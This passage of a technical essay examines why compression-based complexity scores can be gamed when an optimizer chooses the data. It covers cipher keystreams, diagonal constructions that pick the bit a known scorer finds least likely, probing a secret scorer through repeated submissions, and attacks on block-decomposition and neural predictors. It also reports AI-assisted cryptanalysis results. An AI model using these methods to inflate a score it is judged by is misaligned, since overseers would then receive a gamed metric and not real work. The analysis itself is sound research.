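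Wee's proof covers two ways the decompressor could rebuild f(s). If it queries the oracle at s, then anyone can recover s by compressing f(s), running the decompressor and reading its queries, but a random function is almost certainly too hard to invert this way. If it rebuilds f(s) without that query, the compressed file must contain most of the information in f(s). A compressor and decompressor that regularly revealed s, or regularly rebuilt f(s) without the query from a file too small to hold that information, would give a description of f too short for a random function.

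A compressor would give the files in Wee's example almost the top score, but a scorer that also consulted the oracle could recognise them and mark them down. No such extra rule works against keystreams. An optimizer who knows that the scorer is a compressor might therefore not need a full pseudorandom generator. But Wee's example depends on an imaginary oracle, so it does not supply such files in practice. Even this weaker approach needs one-way functions, by the theorem of Haitner and colleagues.

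Haitner and colleagues also show that unpredictable bits do not guarantee an incompressible file. Their example is a generator's output followed by its seed. If the file is a megabyte of keystream followed by its key, a language model reading from left to right cannot predict the keystream and reaches the key too late to save any space. A compressor that reads the end of the file first can store only the key.

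### The parallel for circuit size

In their 1990s paper *Natural Proofs*, Razborov and Rudich found a similar obstacle for circuit size. A file of 2^23 bits, about a megabyte, can be read as the truth table of a function with 23 input bits. The size of the smallest circuit that computes this function is another measure of the file's complexity.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had shown how to keep that circuit small while the table looks random. They use a generator that doubles the length of its seed. To find the bit at a given position, they go through the position's binary digits in order. For each digit, they apply the generator to the current seed and keep the left half of the output if the digit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. That half becomes the seed for the next digit. After 23 rounds, one bit of the result goes into the table. As with ChaCha20, a fast scorer that could measure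 circuit size would break the generator.

Razborov and Rudich applied this to proofs that a function needs a large circuit. Such a proof typically finds a property that the function has and that functions with small circuits lack. They observed that in nearly all known proofs this was a natural property, the kind of fast test that Goldberg and colleagues define, so it would serve as a distinguisher. Therefore, if there are generators secure against attacks that run for 2^(k^ε) steps on a k-bit seed, for some ε above zero, a proof that uses a natural property cannot show that a problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. This is more security than the usual definition of a generator requires.

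Progress on such proofs remains slow. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has proved even that some function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input length. The difficulty of measuring complexity therefore also hinders one way of proving that cryptography is secure.

### Attacks on cryptography in 2026

Without a proof of security, people trust a cipher because attempts to break it have failed, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce serious attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices,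 which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In about 60 hours, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had known that such a symmetry would help an attacker but had not found it.

The symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. For HAWK-512, Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that security fell from the 128-bit target to at most 108 bits, and possibly to 81. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the security but make HAWK less efficient.

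None of this carries over to ChaCha20. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical object that is easy to compute with but hard to reverse without a secret shortcut. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that people have found only a handful of such objects. Attackers can exploit their neat structure. A stream cipher needs no shortcut, so its designers can scramble the key as messily as they like. ChaCha20 mixes additions with XORs, and Aumasson explains that each operation spoils the simple algebra of the other. He concedes that this lack of structure also rules out security proofs that reduce a scheme to a well-studied problem.

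The attack on HAWK is also weak evidence against one-way functions in general, since HAWK was a single candidate and one secure function is enough. Even digital signatures don't depend on lattices, because they can be built from any one-way function. A cautious optimizer can also XOR the keystreams of two unrelated ciphers under independent keys. The result is secure as long as one of the ciphers is, because an attacker who could tell it from random data could do the same for either keystream alone, by generating the other and XORing the two. This requires a second key and a slightly longer program.

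AI systems have also attacked ciphers directly. Most ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step over multiple rounds, and researchers test them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) and IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado* report a result from Meta, in addition to Anthropic's results.

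| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in full | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, still impractical | Anthropic |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | key recovered in under an hour on a desktop computer | Anthropic |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | practical key recovery | Anthropic |
| AEGIS-128L | 4 | 10 | output told from random data with 65,536 encryptions | EconoTimes |

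Meta's models also tried 17 strategies on the full AEGIS-128L, and all failed. The result closest to ChaCha20 is on Salsa20, an earlier cipher by the same designer. Anthropic improved existing attacks on it by a factor of less than ten, which is equivalent to shortening the key by at most about three bits.

Scorers are also in a worse position than the attackers in these studies. The attack on AES needs the encryptions of 2^105 texts chosen by the attacker, and Meta's tests let the attacker choose the nonce. A scorer cannot choose any of the inputs, and a megabyte of AES output contains only 62,500 blocks.

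### Results on the underlying problems

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each unexpectedly refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. A 3-SAT problem asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables.

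Finding a cipher key is a 3-SAT problem too, with a variable for each key bit and each logic gate in the cipher. ChaCha20 needs tens of thousands of variables, for which the new formula gives a number of steps with thousands of digits, while the number of possible keys, 2^256, has only 78. The speedup is slight, and it disappears whenever the translation into 3-SAT needs many more variables than the original problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds this for several network problems, where the translation uses on the order of n log n variables. A running time of exp(n/√log n) is also far from polynomial, so one-way functions can still exist. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT asked OpenAI whether the result affected encryption, and the company had checked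 and was reasonably sure that it broke nothing.

Structured lattices have fared worse. New attacks that need no quantum computer build on the refutation and take slightly less than exponential time, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports. On November 30, Anthropic also published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial. The algorithm is useless in practice because it needs 2^1000 quantum bits or more, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). But the finding still lowers confidence in one family of candidate one-way functions. Anthropic's three other papers raised the company's confidence in lattices without the extra structure,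 according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

In *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow asks why computers have become so good at translation, Go and protein folding while encryption has stayed secure. He calls this "Optiland", a world where the only hard problems are the ones people want to be hard. He tentatively suggests that machine learning works by finding a compressed version of its data that keeps the structure and drops the random part. Cryptography is designed to look completely random, so a learning algorithm would find no structure to use.

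This fits the theorems about compression, but it doesn't explain why designers have managed to make functions that look so random. Selection may be part of the answer, since schemes that fail in review seldom reach wide use. Anthropic notes that SIKE, an earlier candidate for the US standards, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The ciphers that protect everyday traffic have survived review, and an optimizer can use the same ones.

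## A simple string built to defeat one known scorer

A cipher's output fools every fast scorer, but only if the cipher is secure, which nobody has proved. An optimizer with a copy of one particular scorer can fool that scorer without this assumption. It runs the scorer while building the string and picks the bits that the scorer compresses worst. The string is still simple, because the scorer's code and a short loop are enough to reproduce it.

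### Always choosing the less likely bit

The attack is easiest on a compressor that combines a next-bit predictor with arithmetic coding, so that a bit with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. If the optimizer always appends the bit with the lower probability, every bit costs at least one bit of code, and an n-bit string x built this way has

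L(x) ≥ n

A program that prints x needs the predictor, the loop that picks the bits, and the number n. Hence

K(x) ≤ (length of the predictor's code) + O(log n)

The program calls the predictor n times. The scorer has to do the same to compress x, so making the string takes about as much computing as scoring it.

Laplace's rule is a simple predictor to try this on. After t bits, of which k were 1s, it assigns probability (k+1)/(t+2) to the next bit being 1. Suppose the optimizer breaks ties by choosing 0.

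| Bits so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Bit chosen | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |

The four bits have a total code length of log₂(2 × 3 × 2 × 5/2) = log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits. After every even number of bits the counts are equal, and the tie gives a 0. There is then one more 0 than 1, so the next bit is a 1, and the string continues 0101... At 8,000,000 bits, its code length under Laplace's rule is about 8,000,011 bits. zlib would shrink the same file to about a kilobyte, because the attack exploits the weaknesses of only one scorer.

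The program is a short description only if the predictor is short compared with the string. Laplace's rule takes a line of code. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits, so a program that contains it is 2,000 times longer than a megabyte file. The optimizer could still earn a top score for such a file, but the file would be simple in any useful sense only if it were longer than two gigabytes. The program for a keystream takes under 5,000 bits, however large the model is.

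### Putnam, Dawid and Legg

Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963, before it was used against compressors. He was responding to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2016) sets out the two conditions Putnam placed on a prediction method. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability the method gives to the pattern's next instance must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. The method must also be computable. Putnam's proof that no method can meet both conditions was somewhat complicated, but *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces it to one rule, which is to always choose a next bit that the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the method is computable, so is the resulting string, and the method fails the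 first condition on it. Putnam concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist.

Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously the kind of law Putnam had in mind, such as one that singles out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. He wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. That restriction is reasonable for data from nature, but it doesn't help the designer of a scorer, because the optimizer supplies the data and will produce an unnatural pattern whenever it scores well.

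Statisticians met the same problem in weather forecasting. If a forecaster is calibrated, then it rains, for example, on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence, by letting rain fall with a probability that always differs from the forecast. In a published comment on the paper, Dawid removed the chance element by making the next bit 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This again produces 0101... when the forecasts come from Laplace's rule.

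Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), construct a forecaster with a partial defence against Dawid's adversary. Its forecasts drift so close to 0.5 that nobody who reads them with finite precision can detect the bias. This preserves the forecaster's calibration but doesn't help a compressor, because a forecast of 0.5 takes one bit of code per bit of data, so the string still gets the full complexity score.

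Randomness alone is no defence either. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) considers a forecaster who picks a forecasting scheme at random each day, and points out that the adversary needs only the announced probability. If the predictor hides its probabilities and outputs random guesses, the optimizer can estimate the probabilities by running the predictor many times.

Belot also proves that, in a topological sense, a typical sequence defeats every computable forecaster, though most of those sequences are far from simple. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) examines how simple a fooling sequence can be. For every predictor of complexity m that outputs a definite guess, Legg constructs a sequence on which every guess is wrong and whose complexity is at most m plus a constant. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up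 to m must therefore have a complexity of at least about m. Legg shows that the argument also works when the complexity measure counts running time, because flipping a predicted bit takes almost no time.

The limit on length is mild, however. According to another of Legg's results, a predictor of little more than 5,000 bits could eventually learn every sequence that a 5,000-bit program prints, which would include keystreams. It would run all those programs in parallel, which takes on the order of 2^5000 times as long as running one. It would also have to contain the number of those programs that never stop printing, which no general method can compute. The running time therefore protects a cipher, while a string built from the less likely bits works mainly because the scorer's code is fixed.

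### Searching for the first string a compressor cannot shorten

zlib contains no next-bit predictor, so the optimizer has no probabilities to compare. It can still treat the compressor as a sealed box. It goes through the n-bit strings in order, compresses each one, and prints the first whose compressed form has at least n bits. The earlier counting argument guarantees that such a string exists. For a compressor C,

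K(x) ≤ (length of C's code) + O(log n)

The phrase "the first string of 8,000,000 bits that zlib cannot shorten" resembles the one in the Berry paradox, but it creates no contradiction, because zlib's code length is only an upper bound on complexity.

The search may have to go through nearly all 2^n strings. With a compressor such as zlib, it stops much earlier, at a string whose opening run of zeros is too short to be worth compressing. If that run has z zeros, the search has still gone through at least 2^(n−z−1) strings. For a one-megabyte string, that number has about 2.4 million digits, even if z is several thousand.

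The optimizer needs a fast method that produces the same string every time. Coin flips would almost immediately produce a string that compression shortens by at most one bit, since by the same counting argument more than half of all strings have this property. But the string would almost never be simple, and a second run would produce a different one.

The rule of picking the less likely bit can be applied to compressors in general, but it is too slow. A compressor whose files mark their own ends implicitly gives each n-bit string x a weight of 2^−L(x), where L(x) is the string's code length, and these weights add up to at most 1. The optimizer could compare the total weight of all strings that begin with 0 to that of all strings that begin with 1, keep the lighter half, and repeat for each later bit. After n steps, the one remaining string would have a weight of at most 2^−n, so its code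 length would be at least n. However, the first comparison alone involves 2^n weights. The attack is fast against a predictor because the predictor's probabilities already contain these totals.

### One fixed string from a randomized algorithm

A pseudodeterministic algorithm uses randomness but gives the same answer on almost every run. Gat and Goldwasser introduced the idea and asked whether such an algorithm could quickly produce an n-bit prime number. Testing random numbers finds a prime quickly, but a different one each time.

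Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, answered yes for infinitely many lengths n, without any unproved assumption. Their theorem covers every property of strings that meets two conditions:

- It is dense, meaning that for some constant ρ at least a 1/n^ρ fraction of the n-bit strings have it.
- A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a string has it.

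For each such property there are a randomized polynomial-time algorithm B and a fixed sequence of strings x_n with the property, such that

Pr[B prints x_n] ≥ 1 − 2^−n for infinitely many n

At the remaining lengths, B prints x_n or reports failure, except with probability at most 2^−n.

To attack a compressor C, the optimizer can use the property "C shortens x by at most one bit". More than half of all n-bit strings have this property, and running C once on a string is enough to check it. The more obvious property, "C does not shorten x", might not be dense, because a compressor whose output does not mark its own end can shorten every n-bit string but one.

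At the lengths where B succeeds, the string has a very short description. Lu and Oliveira describe a randomized version of K^t, written rK^t, which counts a program if it prints x within the time limit with probability at least 2/3. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives

rK^t(x_n) ≤ log₂ n + O(1)

for a polynomial time limit t. The constant covers the code of B and of C, and log₂ n is about 23 bits for a megabyte.

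The proof starts with brute-force search at a small length n₀, which takes exponential time. A construction by Chen and Tell turns that computation into a list of candidate strings at a greater length, n₁ = n₀^β for a constant β. If the list contains a string with the property, searching the list is much faster than brute force at length n₁. If it contains none, the property test distinguishes the list from random strings, and a randomized algorithm can use that test to recompute the brute-force answer for n₀ in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues repeat the step about log n₀ times. Either one of the lists contains no string with the property, or the search eventually takes only polynomial time in the length.

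This improves on a method from *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016), but it is still of little practical use to an optimizer. The theorem does not identify the successful lengths, and they may be far apart. Even with the most favourable constants, the proof guarantees only one success between n₀ and roughly 2^n₀, so an optimizer that starts at 100 bits might have to go on to 2^100 bits, with no guarantee of success at a chosen length such as 8,000,000 bits.

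The optimizer also needs the scorer's source code. The list of candidates depends on the code of the program that tests the property, so two versions of zlib that always give identical results could lead to different strings.

### Doing without coin flips

A deterministic algorithm that worked efficiently at every length would be a much better attack, and most complexity theorists would expect one to exist. Its existence would follow from the conjecture that some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of exponential size at almost every input length. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed how to turn such a problem into a generator with so few seeds that the optimizer can try them all. For any polynomial-time scorer, at least one of the generator's outputs would have the required property, and the optimizer would print the first that did.

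Proving that conjecture seems far off. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody had shown by 2023 even that these problems need circuits that grow faster than linearly. For primes, Lu and Oliveira report that the fastest deterministic method takes time roughly 2^(n/2).

Suppose the optimizer has only the decompressor, as a circuit that turns n bits into m > n bits, and must find a string that the circuit never outputs. Complexity theorists call this task range avoidance, and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) defines LexAvoid as the first such string in alphabetical order. A random string is very likely to work when m is well above n. According to *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025), a deterministic algorithm that works for every such circuit would produce strings with the highest possible K^t for polynomial t, as well as truth tables of functions that need large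 circuits.

A circuit can treat its input as a program and run it for t steps. A string that this circuit never outputs has no short program that finishes in t steps. If a function has a small circuit, a short program can produce its truth table within t steps, so any string outside the range is the truth table of a function that needs a large circuit. An efficient deterministic algorithm for finding such strings would therefore give an explicit hard function, which researchers have long failed to find. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) gives evidence that no efficient deterministic algorithm solves range avoidance for every circuit.

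If P = NP, however, the optimizer could efficiently find the first string outside the range. It would fix one bit at a time, checking whether any string with a given beginning lies outside the range, and P = NP would make each check easy. No cipher would then be secure, but an optimizer could still fool any fast compressor whose decompressor it had.

### Larger scorers

The designer can repair a scorer once the fooling string is known. If the scorer uses a predictor P, the designer adds a second predictor that always predicts, with certainty, the bit to which P assigns the lower probability, and then averages the probabilities the two assign to whole strings. The code length of any string that P handled well grows by at most one bit, because P still contributes half of the average. The old fooling string now has a code length of at most one bit.

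The optimizer then applies the same rule to the average. With Laplace's rule, the repaired predictor gives a first bit of 0 a probability of 3/4, so the optimizer starts with 1. This eliminates the added predictor, so Laplace's rule alone determines the remaining bits, and the string is 10010101... Its first four bits have a code length of log₂(60), about 5.9 bits. Each repair adds a little to the scorer's code and running time, and the next fooling string needs only slightly more of both.

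Averaging over every computable predictor would end the sequence of repairs, but Sterkenburg explains that the resulting predictor is not computable. Solomonoff's theory of induction uses a broader average that a program can approximate ever more closely, but the program can't tell how close it is. Sterkenburg shows by the same argument that the corresponding predictors can be defeated at that level and at every further level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

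The optimizer can also take an average itself, in order to fool many scorers with one string. If it picks the less likely bits under the average of m predictors, the string has a code length of at least

n − log₂ m

under each of the m. A designer who secretly chose one of a thousand published scorers would therefore gain at most ten bits. A predictor with a secret 256-bit key would be much better protected, because the optimizer would have to average over 2^256 versions.

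### More computing time in place of a secret

An optimizer with more time than the scorer may be able to fool every scorer within a given time limit, even after it publishes its seed. Ball and Guan (2026), in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, study functions f that turn a short seed s into a string of N bits in T steps, and for which

Pr[ K^t(f(s) | s) ≤ αN ] ≤ ε

for a time limit t well below T. Here K^t(f(s) | s) is the length of the shortest program that prints f(s) within t steps when it receives s as input, α is close to 1, and ε is tiny. Someone who has the seed and T steps can print the string from almost nothing, while someone with the same seed and only t steps needs a program almost as long as the string.

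Ball and Guan want such functions for protocols in which a computer proves it is storing a large file. The file must have a short description so that the other side can specify it, but the computer must not be able to delete the file and regenerate it quickly when challenged.

Their construction uses a generator that fools even tests that are allowed to guess. One such test guesses a short program, runs it for t steps and accepts if the program prints the string. Random strings almost never pass, so the generator's outputs almost never pass either. The generator's running time is polynomial in t but must be longer than t. Otherwise the generator and its seed would together be a short program that prints the output within t steps.

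The construction assumes that some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) requires exponential-size circuits, even if they are nondeterministic. This assumption is about worst-case hardness and does not require one-way functions. So the optimizer needs no secret for this attack, but it must use more computation than the scorer.

If a scorer uses 10^18 operations on a megabyte file, an optimizer that picks the less likely bits must perform about as many. ChaCha20 can generate a megabyte with 15 million. If the scorer is secret, the optimizer's attack works only if it can submit files and read precise scores. It can then submit the current string with a 0 added and with a 1 added, keep whichever scores higher, and finish a megabyte after 16 million submissions. With a cipher, the optimizer doesn't have to run the scorer or submit test files, but it does have to keep its key secret.

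## Stronger compressors tested on weak generators

The zlib compressor detects only repeats and uneven symbol frequencies. A scorer with more computing power could search for the program that generated a file. Researchers have tried this on data from simple rules and from random number generators that are not cryptographically secure.

### A graph that fools entropy

*Low Algorithmic Complexity Entropy-deceiving Graphs* (Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér, 2016) presents a family of graphs designed to fool measures based on Shannon entropy. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and the degree of a node is the number of edges it has. The construction starts with an edge between nodes 1 and 2. Then, starting from node 2, it joins each node in turn to the nodes that follow until its degree equals its number. Node 2 gets an edge to node 3, node 3 gets edges to 4 and 5, and node 4 gets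 edges to 5, 6 and 7.

In a large graph, about 62 percent of the nodes reach a degree equal to their own number, so the list of degrees starts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The construction stops before the remaining nodes are complete, and their degrees decline to 1. Entropy is highest when all symbols are equally common, and no degree occurs more than three times, so the list has nearly the highest possible entropy. Yet a program of a few lines prints the whole graph. The pattern is also easy to find, because subtracting each degree from the next gives a long row of 1s for the completed nodes.

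The graph looks much simpler as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Zenil and colleagues state that the entropy of this matrix tends to zero as the graph grows. That holds for long blocks of the matrix, since the 1s in each row form one run, broken only at the diagonal. But the entropy of single entries is roughly 0.8 bits, because their construction gives a large graph about 24 percent of all possible edges.

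By contrast, a matrix filled with the binary digits of π has entries with nearly maximal entropy, if the digits are as evenly spread as mathematicians believe, but its degrees all cluster around half the number of nodes. A graph's entropy score therefore depends on which description of the graph is used to compute it.

### Searching all small programs

Zenil and colleagues report that an estimate based on small programs gives their graph a lower complexity than either entropy or the compressor Compress. The estimate relies on a theorem of Levin's. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints x when coin flips choose its program. Then

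K(x) = log₂(1/m(x)) + O(1)

so a string that many short programs print has low complexity. One can estimate m(x) by running every small program and counting the outputs.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) describes such a search over more than 25 trillion Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each machine had five internal states and two symbols. The search produced a table of values, written CTM(s), for every string s shorter than 12 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits. CTM(s) is log₂(1/D(s)), where D(s) is the share of the halting machines that printed s. Some strings that look random, such as 001010110101, are common outputs.

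*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) reports that the search took four hours for machines with four states and 450 days for machines with five. At the same speed, six states would take more than 4,000 years.

For longer objects, they propose the block decomposition method. It cuts the object X into blocks short enough for the table, then adds up

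BDM(X) = Σ ( CTM(x_i) + log₂ m_i )

over the distinct blocks x_i, where m_i is the number of times that x_i occurs. Their example is the 18-bit string 0101...01, cut into overlapping windows of 12 bits. Four windows are 010101010101 and three are 101010101010. Each has a table value of 26.99 bits, so the total is 26.99 + 26.99 + 2 + 1.58, or about 57.6 bits. Writing the string out in full takes only 18.

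In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) objects that the method drops an O(1) term. He argues that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities below about 20, and calls the approach "only suggestive and can not be proved correct". Zenil and colleagues defend the method by reporting that the table values agree closely with the number of instructions the machines used, and that other simple models of computation give similar rankings. This supports using the table to rank very short strings, but not to measure their complexity in bits.

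The formula has a more serious problem with long files, because without overlaps the score doesn't depend on the order of the blocks. There are only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks, so a megabyte of coin flips contains each of them about 163 times. Its score is at most around 200,000 bits, far below its true complexity of about 8,000,000. An optimizer could match that score with a file that lists all 4,096 blocks in counting order 163 times, which even zlib would shrink to under ten kilobytes.

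Some of the method's developers, in a paper by Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, have since proposed a new version. They acknowledge that the original treats distinct blocks as independent even when one short program generates them all, and that it becomes almost the same as block entropy on very large objects. The new version describes some blocks in full and the others by how they differ from those. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, and a table of description lengths for every pair of blocks would be impractical to compute for all but very short blocks. The score also still depends only on which blocks occur and how often, so with 12-bit blocks it must give the counting file and a megabyte of coin flips nearly the same value.

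Vitányi has more confidence in ordinary compressors because he assumes that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as the digits of π, but an optimizer can produce such constructs.

### Predicting linear congruential generators

A neural network can learn to predict a generator without anyone listing candidate programs for it. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, tried this on linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the one before:

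x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by the modulus m. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and tested them on sequences with values of a and c that had not appeared in training, so the networks had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence.

When the modulus was the same in training and testing, a two-layer network could handle moduli up to 2^32. Training at that size used about a million sequences of 512 numbers and took 22 hours on four graphics processors, and only one run in five reached and held 100 percent accuracy. The number of earlier outputs the network needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many. A six-layer network also handled moduli up to 2^16 that were absent from its training data, though for this task the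 researchers counted 60 percent accuracy as success.

The trained networks exploit a regularity in the binary digits. With m = 8, a = 5, c = 3 and a start at 0, the sequence is

000, 011, 010, 101, 100, 111, 110, 001

and then repeats. The last digit alternates, the middle digit repeats every four numbers, and the first digit repeats every eight. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m values, the k-th lowest digit repeats every 2^k numbers.

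To predict each number, the network gives the most weight to the number 2^k places back, where k is as large as the sequence so far allows, and copies that number's k lowest digits. It computes the higher digits from several other earlier numbers, so accuracy jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When Tao and colleagues restricted the network to the one or two earlier numbers with the most weight, it could still copy the low digits but mostly failed on the high ones.

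When the modulus is unknown, one component of the network estimates it using the largest number so far in the sequence. The researchers replaced this component's output with the output it produces for a sequence of modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024, although the true modulus was 2,048.

Algebra does the same job with far less data. For the sequences in these tests with a power of two as modulus, three consecutive outputs are enough:

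a = (x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ − x₀) mod m
c = x₁ − a·x₀ mod m

In the example, a is −1/3 modulo 8, which equals 5 because 3 × 5 and −1 leave the same remainder when divided by 8. A scorer built to check for this generator would need no training and almost no computing time. The network's advantage is that nobody had to program the method into it.

### Generators that scramble their output

Permuted congruential generators output only a scrambled part of the sequence x_t. One version with a 16-bit state XORs the upper eight bits into the lower eight, keeps the lower eight, and rotates them by an amount set by the top three bits of the state. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, uses a 128-bit version by default.

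Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks of up to about 50 million parameters on these generators, with moduli m from 2^14 to 2^22. A network needed about ½√m earlier outputs to reach 90 percent accuracy, which is 128 for a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22. Accuracy was 99.1 percent for a modulus of 2^18 after 512 outputs, 97.0 percent for 2^20 after 640, and 92.6 percent for 2^22 after 1,279.

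Hiding most of the output slowed the networks but did not prevent accurate prediction. When a plain congruential generator with modulus 2^16 revealed only the top bit of each number, a network predicted that bit with 95 percent accuracy by the 256th output.

With moduli of 2^20 and above, the networks could not learn from scratch within Tao and Barkeshli's training budget. After 75,000 training steps at 2^20, accuracy was only 4 percent at the 640th output. The researchers overcame this by starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus and mixing in a few sequences from smaller moduli, at first 1 percent of the total. This works because the network's internal grouping of numbers carries over to the larger modulus. The network groups numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary digits and treats rotated versions of a pattern as equivalent. Researchers do not yet know how it uses these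 groups to make a prediction.

Excluding training, the network's operations per sequence grow far more slowly with m than those of brute force, which tries every multiplier, increment and starting state. By the formulas in the paper, the final round of training at m = 2^22 takes about 10^19 operations, while brute force needs about 10^17 to solve one sequence. The network therefore saves work only if the scorer will process more than about a hundred files from the same type of generator.

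If the square-root rule still held at the size of NumPy's default generator, a network would need 2^63 earlier outputs, about 74 billion gigabytes, to predict the next one. Tao and Barkeshli describe a mathematical attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, or 512 bytes. The attack can take 20,000 processor hours and requires knowing the modulus, the multiplier and the scrambling step. An optimizer that uses this generator would therefore fool a trained network of this kind, but a scorer that runs the attack could detect it.

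### Why a cipher is harder to learn

Networks can learn these generators because a partial solution improves their predictions. A network that has found only the alternating last digit already predicts better than chance, and training can build on that to find the next digit. With a cipher, a nearly correct key doesn't improve predictions, so training has nothing to build on until the whole key is right.

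Congruential generators with small and large moduli are also similar enough that training on one helps with the other. But the largest modulus in these experiments was 2^32, while a ChaCha20 key has 2^256 possible values.

A permuted congruential generator uses much the same basic operations as ChaCha20. For each output, it performs one multiplication and one addition, followed by a few shifts, XORs and rotations. ChaCha20 performs hundreds of such operations before it outputs anything.

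A transformer could probably carry out all those steps. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) analyses how transformers can express two common generators and builds a transformer that simulates the Mersenne Twister. However, a transformer would still lack the cipher's key. Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers can make progress on cryptographically secure generators, but no efficient predictor can if the cipher is sound.

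### Models that write the program

A language model that can write code could compress a file by writing a short program that prints it. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues turned this into a benchmark in *The Kolmogorov Test* (2025). They gave models sequences from recorded speech, human DNA and Wikipedia, mostly 128 bytes long, and asked for the shortest Python program that prints each one. They also made synthetic sequences by running random programs in a small language they designed.

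Yoran and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of programs that printed the right sequence. They trained one of the models, SeqCoder-8B, on a million synthetic sequences and the programs that produced them.

| Model | 16-bit audio | DNA | Text | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
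| Llama-3.1-405B | 35.6 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| SeqCoder-8B | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.5 |

Even GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 33 to 94 percent longer than the same data compressed with gzip, which is based on the same format as zlib. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs by hand, and more than 95 percent of those for natural data mostly repeated the input. On synthetic data, SeqCoder-8B's correct programs were only 56 percent as long as the gzip versions. A model can evidently learn to recover programs of a type it has trained on, but this skill did not transfer to speech, DNA or text.

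Yoran and colleagues say nobody can game their metric. This is largely true, because the benchmark fixes the data and scores the compressor. A model can improve its score only by submitting a shorter program, and the tester can run that program to check that it prints the sequence. If the model misses a pattern, its own score gets worse.

A complexity score for data reverses these incentives. The compressor is fixed and the optimizer chooses the data, so every pattern the compressor misses raises the optimizer's score.

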